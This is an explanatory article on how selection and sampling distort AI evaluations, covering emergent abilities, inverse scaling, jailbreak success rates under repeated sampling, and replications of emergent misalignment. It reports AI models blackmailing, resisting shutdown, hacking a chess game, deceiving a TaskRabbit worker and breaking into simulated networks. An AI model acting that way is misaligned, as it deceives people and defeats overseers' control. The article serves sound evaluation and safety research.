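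Zhao and colleagues deliberately picked the extremes from 250 seeds for the counting task. Seed 93 gave the most sudden curve and seed 205 the straightest, though the data and settings were the same. Sharing a seed doesn't link models of different sizes, because the random starting values of a small network have no meaningful relation to those of a larger one. Each curve is in effect a series of separate draws, so a researcher with enough seeds can find a curve to support either side of the debate over whether abilities emerge suddenly.

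On the addition task, however, highly successful runs first appeared abruptly, once the models had three layers or two attention heads (the parts that pick out which earlier tokens to use) per layer. So there was a real minimum size. But most runs at that size still failed, and a graph with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

The two groups also remained under a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer. This is evidence that pass-or-fail scoring alone does not create the split.

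### Eighty restarts on MMLU

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, then continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs of the 0.5B model scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or higher. The distribution of their losses also had two peaks, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored about as well as guessing or better. A larger 1.5B model did so consistently with only 10%.

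Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the main difference between the groups is whether a model had learned to answer with one of the four letters. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the sudden improvements on MMLU to learning this format, which could explain why many questions cross the cutoff together. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of history or law appears suddenly. A trained model whose top layers are reset may also behave differently from one trained from scratch.

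Larger models' scores don't always vary less between runs, either. In a test of turning English statements into questions, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong grammatical rule and applied it consistently.

### Sparse attention and stable averages

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) investigates what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. The study used Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints, and examined ten training runs with different seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, did. Larger models also learned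 it earlier on average.

Within a run, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two checkpoints. Schaeffer and colleagues' example assumes that this same probability changes smoothly. The rise came when a few attention heads stopped attending to the whole text and focused on the few tokens that mattered.

The researchers then tested whether these attention patterns caused the jump. They copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it. With nothing else changed, the earlier model could then do most of the task. They had chosen the heads that helped most on the prompt they tested, so the effect may be smaller on other prompts. Stronger evidence comes from an artificial task in which each output depended on three of 16 input bits. Normally the models made no progress for long periods,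 but when the researchers steered attention towards the right bits, the models learned smoothly and almost at once. The language experiments cover only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

The same five sizes and ten seeds look much more stable on ordinary benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared these 50 Pythia training runs and found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. But on several of the harder benchmarks, every model scored no better than guessing, so stable scores there don't show whether abilities appear at random.

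Both findings can be true because a benchmark combines many abilities, and if each appears at a different time, their average can rise smoothly. Consistent with this, two runs of the same size had similar overall scores, but their agreement on which option to choose was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Random jumps are therefore a bigger problem for studies of one narrow ability than for comparisons of broad averages.

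The model size at which an ability appears also depends on more than luck. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat random guessing while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize selected for the opposite extreme by offering money for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The contest received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11 (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). One winning task, Memo Trap, asks models to finish a famous quotation with a different ending, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending.

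Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores still fell on four tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell and then rose on the six below, a pattern called *U-shaped scaling*. The last four columns give accuracy in percent by number of parameters.

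| Task | Questions | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 315 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Sig Figs | 20,897 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Modus Tollens | 1,236 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Resisting Correction | 7,344 | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| NeQA | 300 | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Memo Trap | 936 | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |

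Although this looks like regression to the mean, the original declines were probably not due to luck. If they had been, they should have mostly disappeared on a new family of models, but PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model still did worse than its 1-billion-parameter model on ten of the 11 tasks. The organizers received the PaLM results only after the contest, so they did not affect the choice of winners.

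Luck in the choice of questions can't easily explain the recovery either. The weakest case is NeQA, which rises 11 points from its lowest score, or about 2.9 standard errors if the errors are independent. The other five rises are all more than four standard errors. The Modus Tollens result is less certain than a result from 1,236 questions would usually be, because the correct answer is always "yes", so a model that becomes slightly more inclined to say "yes" can go from 0% to 100%.

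Regression to the mean doesn't require measurement error, though. Most tasks get easier as models grow, but the contest picked ones that got harder over a certain range of sizes. Even if every score were exact, we would expect the trend on these tasks over the next range to be closer to the usual improvement. This makes the reversal less surprising, but it doesn't explain what changed in the models.

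Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier *distractor task*. On their account, small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the real task. In the Hindsight Neglect task, the model has to say whether a bet was a good decision, after seeing ten examples in which the good bets all won and the bad ones all lost. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Guessing would get about half of these final questions right, but the 8-billion-parameter model got 20%, probably because it was judging the bets by their outcomes.

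They didn't test this explanation directly, but their experiments with prompts fit it. The largest PaLM model's score on NeQA, which adds "not" to ordinary questions, rose from 40% to 89% when the prompt included one example with step-by-step reasoning. Evidently, the model could handle the negation but had been answering the question without the "not".

Giving the model one example without reasoning was a simpler but less reliable fix. Wei, Kim and colleagues report that it stopped the decline on the four tasks where scores had kept falling. But on one of them, which asks the model to break a repeating pattern, the largest model scored 24.4% when each question came with a different random example and only 0.2% when every question came with the same one.

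The U shape could also partly reflect luck in training, because the PaLM results come from one model per size. In Zhao and colleagues' counting experiment, average accuracy fell and then rose as the models got wider. The share of runs that succeeded also dipped, but accuracy among those runs rose throughout.

The term "U-shaped" can overstate the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues note that on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. The table shows the same for Modus Tollens, so the largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six tasks. The pattern also didn't always carry over to other models. GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model, but it did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had kept getting worse.

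### What each explanation covers

The choice of metric best explains jumps on arithmetic and other tasks that require a long, exact answer. It doesn't explain sudden changes in the probability of a single token, or jumps on tasks that require a minimum number of layers. Variation between runs can explain why a jump appears at different model sizes in different graphs, but the direct evidence comes from small or partly retrained models. The choice of tasks makes sudden jumps seem more common than they are, but picking out lucky results can't by itself explain the largest jumps. Inverse scaling on the prize-winning tasks was mostly real over the sizes tested, but it would have been a mistake to assume that it would continue in larger models.

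*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different metric, a different subset of questions and a different prompt, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it. Zhao and colleagues' results are a good reason to also try different seeds. For a safety team trying to predict a dangerous ability, partial credit and longer tests are probably the easiest improvements, because they can reveal progress while the pass rate is still close to zero.

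These doubts are about how suddenly abilities appear, not whether current models have them. In the ten-token example, the largest model gives a fully correct answer 78% of the time, whether or not anyone could have predicted that.

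## When is the best or worst of many attempts the right thing to measure?

Sometimes the most extreme result is what we want to know. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get a dangerous answer from a model and succeeds twice. The two successes prove that the model can give such an answer. If we also know about the 998 failures, we can estimate a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt. The result also shows what an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts might achieve.

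An extreme result can support a claim that a behavior is possible, because one real example is enough, however the team found it. Reporting an extreme is also correct when the claim is about the worst case over K attempts, as long as the team fixes K in advance and publishes it. If the claim is about how often the behavior occurs, reporting only the successes distorts the rate.

### A proof and twelve break-ins

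In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). They confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly and that the code compiles, proves exactly this statement, and passes several independent checking programs. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four more machine checks, all completed without errors.

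Earlier failed attempts don't make the proof any less valid, but we can't calculate a success rate from the proof alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. We can't calculate a success rate from those 377 results either without knowing how many problems the same approach failed to solve.

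Picking the best of many attempts can show that something exists only if the check is reliable. If a checker wrongly accepted one bad proof in 1,000, someone who submitted 5,000 bad proofs would have a 99% chance of getting at least one through. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gives evidence about the rate. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The counts were 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in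 five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are good evidence only that its success rate is above about 78%, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). For GPT-6 Astra, the corresponding lower limit is 66%, even if we count the stopped run as a failure.

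These rates apply to one network, where the models' safeguards were switched off and a misconfiguration gave the models extra access at the start. More runs on Zero Energy would narrow the range, but only tests on other networks could show whether the rate is similar elsewhere.

The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to a single run, apparently the fastest, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

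In an earlier test, there was a bigger gap between showing that a model could succeed and knowing how often it would. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an easier network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of only 10% would have had a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which would also have made it the first to complete the attack.

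### One attempt or 392?

Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that the attack produced the harmful behavior. The *one-shot rate* is the share reached with one attempt per goal, and the *any-of-K rate* is the share reached in at least one of K attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

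any-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The figure of 392 comes from a comparison in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined. Huang's team reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for an older one on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. For the new method, they drew 392 answers per goal, used a scoring program to pick the most harmful-looking one, and had a judge assess it. For the older method, they drew one answer per goal.

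The two numbers measure different things, so the 58-point gap doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. They suggest giving the older method 392 attempts as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repetition alone succeeds. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 attempts per goal, with a baseline that sent each plain request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, the baseline's success rate was 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the same 160 requests, without changing the wording, and the judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. The best attack method in the original study had reached 88%, and many of the others had stayed below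 60%. The two teams didn't use identical judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% tells us little. But a method that gets 50 attempts should at least have to beat 50 repetitions of the plain request.

A one-shot rate isn't enough to calculate an any-of-K rate, because some goals are harder than others. If every goal has a 20% chance per attempt, 49 attempts will reach nearly all of them. If a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, the one-shot rate is also 20%, but 49 attempts reach no more goals than one does. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they tested models under 49 different settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% under most of them, but the any-of-49 rate was much higher under settings that spread the chance of success over more goals.

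*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by assuming that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For example, a curve that has an average of 20% but puts half of the goals below about 6% gives an any-of-49 rate of 66%.

The label "Top-1" is also confusing because papers use it for different quantities. In some it is the any-of-K rate, and in others it is the success rate of the single attack that works best across all goals. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first quantity is 100% and the second is 10%. The second is subject to the winner's curse if the team picks and scores the best attack on the same goals.

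The appropriate rate depends on who might cause the harm. A determined attacker can keep trying, so a developer worried about attackers needs the any-of-K rate for a realistic K. The one-shot rate is more relevant to a user who asks once and accepts the answer.

### Mistakes by automated judges

Most of these studies use a program to decide which answers are harmful. Suppose the judge flags a share h of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones. If the true one-shot rate is α, the measured rate will average:

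measured rate = hα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different mistakes on each model. Those rates imply that it flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

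If we know h and f for each model, we can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − f)/(h − f), which gives 50% for both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that studies check the judge separately on each model and each attack method. Studies rarely do this.

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In one study they cite, a rule-based judge scored Claude Haiku at 24% success and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40%, while a judge based on ChatGPT scored Haiku at 64% and Sonnet at 36%.

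A judge's false alarms distort the measurement much more when there are many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers at random. The measured rate of harm for a single attempt is 1%, which is nearly right, but the measured rate of at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is 98%.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The 2023 paper used one program to pick answers and another to judge them, but both were trained the same way. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, using separate programs for the two jobs lowered the measured rate only modestly. Either the judge made few false alarms, or both programs made the same ones.

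The requests can also be faulty. Chu and colleagues tested 16 categories of ten requests each and singled out political activities as the category with the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying would clearly violate the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The highest-scoring of the 16 categories is especially likely to contain requests that a model has no reason to refuse.

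### Retesting the worst prompt

Automated red teams may try thousands of prompts and report the one that most often produced a harmful answer. Luck inflates that prompt's measured rate. Suppose 1,000 prompts each produce harmful answers 5% of the time, and the team samples ten answers to each. The worst prompt will have an average of 3.7 harmful answers among its ten, but if the team samples ten new answers to that prompt, an average of only 0.5 will be harmful.

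To measure the worst prompt's true rate, the team has to sample new answers from the model. Having the judge rescore the old answers tests only whether random error in its scoring affected the original result.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) evaluated prompts from four automated attack methods ten times each. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when they required all ten evaluations of a prompt to find harm, instead of a single evaluation. The ranking of the methods stayed the same. They conclude that single evaluations overstate success, but ten out of ten is a much stricter standard than one out of one. A prompt that succeeds 95% of the time will succeed in all ten evaluations only about 60% of the time. Averaging the ten evaluations would have given a fairer comparison.

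Removing the randomness from the judge also eliminated the drop, so the drop came from the judge's inconsistency and doesn't show that the model had stopped giving harmful answers.

A developer can measure the rate for the worst prompt well and still not know how often users will send something like it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming deliberately shifts testing towards prompts that cause failures. This shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely those failures are in ordinary use.

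### What zero failures can rule out

A developer may run a safety test and see no failures at all. That doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 1,000, as high as 0.3%. At 0.3%, a billion queries would produce three million failures. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

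The rule assumes that the test queries resemble real ones and that the trials are independent. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts may not be 1,000 independent trials. If some prompts always cause a failure and others never do, the extra answers add no information, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.3%. The rule also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only 60% of them, the limit rises to 5/n.

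Selection can also make a result with no failures misleading. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 trials in a test. If a developer tests 20 variants with this failure rate, each on a separate set of 1,000 queries, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures. Publishing only that variant's result would make it look safer than the others, even though all 20 have the same failure rate.

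### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Clean tests can contain more information than a count of zero. One query might produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and another once in a billion, but a single answer to each will usually look fine. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given query produces the behavior, and use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger deployment. The method works as follows:

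1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test. For one specific harmful output, the researchers can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without sampling thousands of answers.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. The statistics of extreme values gives reasons to expect the highest scores to lie close to such a line.
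4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

In effect, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose that probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast exponent for 10,000 queries is 2.67, which is a probability of about one in 460. The forecast for 100,000 queries is about one in 60.

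The forecasts can also estimate the chance that at least one query produces the behavior. This is the any-of-K formula with a different probability for each query, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce the behavior. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance, it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They based most forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the results with those of a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of extrapolating from the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

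| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The new method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate, with 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

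For safety, it matters whether a forecast is too low or too high. The new method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so it more often erred on the side of caution.

These results mostly concern the probability of one exact output, while an attacker would be satisfied with any useful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a telltale word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. But sampling reintroduces the winner's curse, which inflates the highest estimates. The rates they used to check the forecasts would share this inflation because they came from the same kind of sampling.

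The method also worked for misaligned choices, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions given to the model and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a forecast would be most useful when no tested instruction had pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points. The questions were artificial, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

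The forecasts assume that deployment brings more queries of the same kind, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers or users who find new uses for the model. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a different test set can give quite a different forecast. A small test also may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would be a millionfold increase.

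Searching directly for the worst behavior has different weaknesses. A search can find a failure so rare that it would never occur in practice, or miss a common one because it covered the wrong kind of prompt.

Other methods try to measure small probabilities without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a less safe version of the model, then weights each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the less safe version. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the less safe version counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a single query. Sampling the original model 500 times would have only a 5% chance of producing an answer that rare.

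Eshra and colleagues break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For instance, they could find the most severe tenth of the responses, generate more prompts from the region that produced them, and repeat. Four steps reach events with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. They tested the method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

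Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long or repetitive answers, and the probabilities they found depended heavily on how they generated the prompts. They drew the prompts from random points in another model's internal map of tokens, so the prompts don't resemble ordinary user requests. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see these failures.

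## How well do striking reports of dangerous behaviour hold up?

Reports that a model blackmailed someone or resisted being shut down usually come from a deliberate search. Researchers write a fictional situation, test a model in it and revise the situation until the model does something alarming. They may then present the questions that drew the worst answers and quote the most disturbing transcript.

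Revising a scenario to elicit a dangerous behaviour raises the measured rate in two ways. It favours versions where the behaviour appeared often by chance, which fresh runs would correct, and versions that really are more likely to produce it. Suppose a model always commits blackmail in one version of a story and never does in the other 99. A researcher who finds that one version can run it 1,000 more times and correctly measure a rate of 100%, even though the average across all the versions is 1%. Only testing other versions would reveal the lower average.

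Picking the most telling questions raises the rate in the same two ways and also makes the behavior look broader than it is. If a model gives harmful answers about power and ordinary ones about everything else, a paper that shows only the questions about power will suggest that the model has become harmful in general.

A single quoted transcript doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. It can also make the behavior seem more deliberate than it usually is, because transcripts in which the model states a motive are the most quotable.

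### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including some about killing people or taking over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original rate of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that the original team chose afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". On the team's 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%. Preregistering questions means fixing them before seeing any answers, so the answers can't influence which questions are chosen. Held-out data similarly keeps selection separate from measurement.

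Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment by training a copy of GPT-4o on insecure code. Because any further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training, they also trained a control copy on secure code. On the original eight questions, 7.5% of the insecure-code copy's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the control's. The effect replicated, but at well under half the original rate. Regression to the mean may explain part of the drop, since the original team had picked the questions after seeing how its own models answered them. Differences in training or scoring could also have contributed.

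The table shows average alignment scores from the repeat, where 100% is fully aligned. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Test | Insecure code (%) | Secure code (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight questions chosen afterwards | 84.1 | 95.7 | 11.7 |
| 48 preregistered questions | 83.4 | 89.9 | 6.5 |
| 240 new prompts | 77.0 | 90.4 | 13.4 |

The copy trained on insecure code scored about the same on both sets of original questions. The gap between it and the control is smaller on the 48 because the control did worse on them. In this repeat, the eight questions stand out mainly because an ordinary model answers them almost perfectly, and a study without a control would not have shown this.

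The 240 new prompts are unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, violence and power. The effect was clear on these too, so it doesn't depend on the eight chosen questions. The gap was somewhat smaller than on the eight questions (0.60 standard deviations of individual scores instead of 0.78). Schreiber and Goldstein think this is probably because nobody had picked the new prompts for their results, though completing a sentence is also a different task from answering a question.

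The effect varied widely across the eight questions. The copy trained on insecure code scored 32 points below the control when asked for its wish and 30 points below when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user complained of boredom or about a husband, the gap was only 2 to 3 points. The two largest gaps make up about 60% of the total across all eight questions.

### Two training runs for each open model

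Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second seed for all but one model. Each copy completed the 240 sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. A run counted as showing the effect if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

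Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs, and three more showed it in one. The table gives the gap between the secure and insecure copies of these five models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
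| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The paper's text says that six of the remaining models never showed the effect, but its main table lists seven. According to the detailed results, the seventh is Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no effect with the first seed and has no result for the second. The other six showed no effect with either seed.

"Two out of 12" is a strict count because it requires a significant result in both runs. If each run has a 70% chance of detecting a real effect, both will detect it only 49% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed in its first run, with a p-value of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05. If we instead average each model's two runs and work out the standard errors from the reported p-values, the three models that were significant in only one run also become significant, bringing the total to five out of 12.

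That count may be too high, because those standard errors reflect only random variation in the answers from the copies already trained. Training new copies could give different results, and two runs are too few to show how different. A 95% interval based on the spread between two runs extends 12.7 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it would run from −4.9 to 12.4 on a 0-to-10 scale. False positives are also likely among 23 separate tests. In one run, a model classified as unaffected in the paper did significantly better after training on insecure code.

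Both models with a consistent effect have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models generally had larger gaps (correlation 0.67). The few largest models account for much of the correlation, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that differences between model families could explain it.

The paper's title comes from a more reassuring result. The researchers checked the models at intervals during training and found the latest checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so the paper concludes that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early.

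Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes also selects for luck, so a fresh set of prompts would give a fairer test. The paper does test two early-stopped models more harshly, using instructions designed to bring the misalignment back. With these instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained copy's 52 to 53% and far above the secure copy's 21 to 27%. The instructions brought back less of the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. Stopping early may therefore have hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B but prevented most of it in DeepSeek-V3.1.

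### Other data and other questions

The frequency of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly more misaligned on the 240 prompts. This is less surprising because some of the prompts, like the medical advice, concern human safety. Seven of the 12 models got worse on a separate test of truthfulness.

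In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of questions matters, using 24 prompts from the original study, 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 questions of the kind people commonly ask chatbots. The original questions in their plain format almost always drew the most misaligned answers. That makes them a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see, though it doesn't make the original result false.

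Researchers also trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser extent. If the researchers had compared the model trained on downvoted answers only with the original model, they would have attributed all of the change to the bad answers.

The misalignment rate also depends on the judge and the cutoff, since studies usually count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore used two judges and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. None of their 3,202 test items overlaps with the subject a model was trained on.

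Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets, and for 12 of these they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the test prompts alone were not causing it. Models with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions often misbehaved in different ways, so a single rate doesn't measure how broad the problem is. However, they used only one seed, so some differences between individual models may be due to chance in training.

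### Anecdotes and ape language

A model is *scheming* when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) compares the evidence for scheming with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Such stories were impressive, but researchers hadn't worked out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs.

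Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so we can't tell what other hints the model received.

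They also object to studies that compare a model's behavior with perfect behavior instead of with a control. A study of cheating at chess reported that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game. This seems fair for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. R1 did so in 8%, and the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. They suggest a control for shutdown experiments, in which a model gets equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result may have more to do with the contradiction than with a drive to survive.

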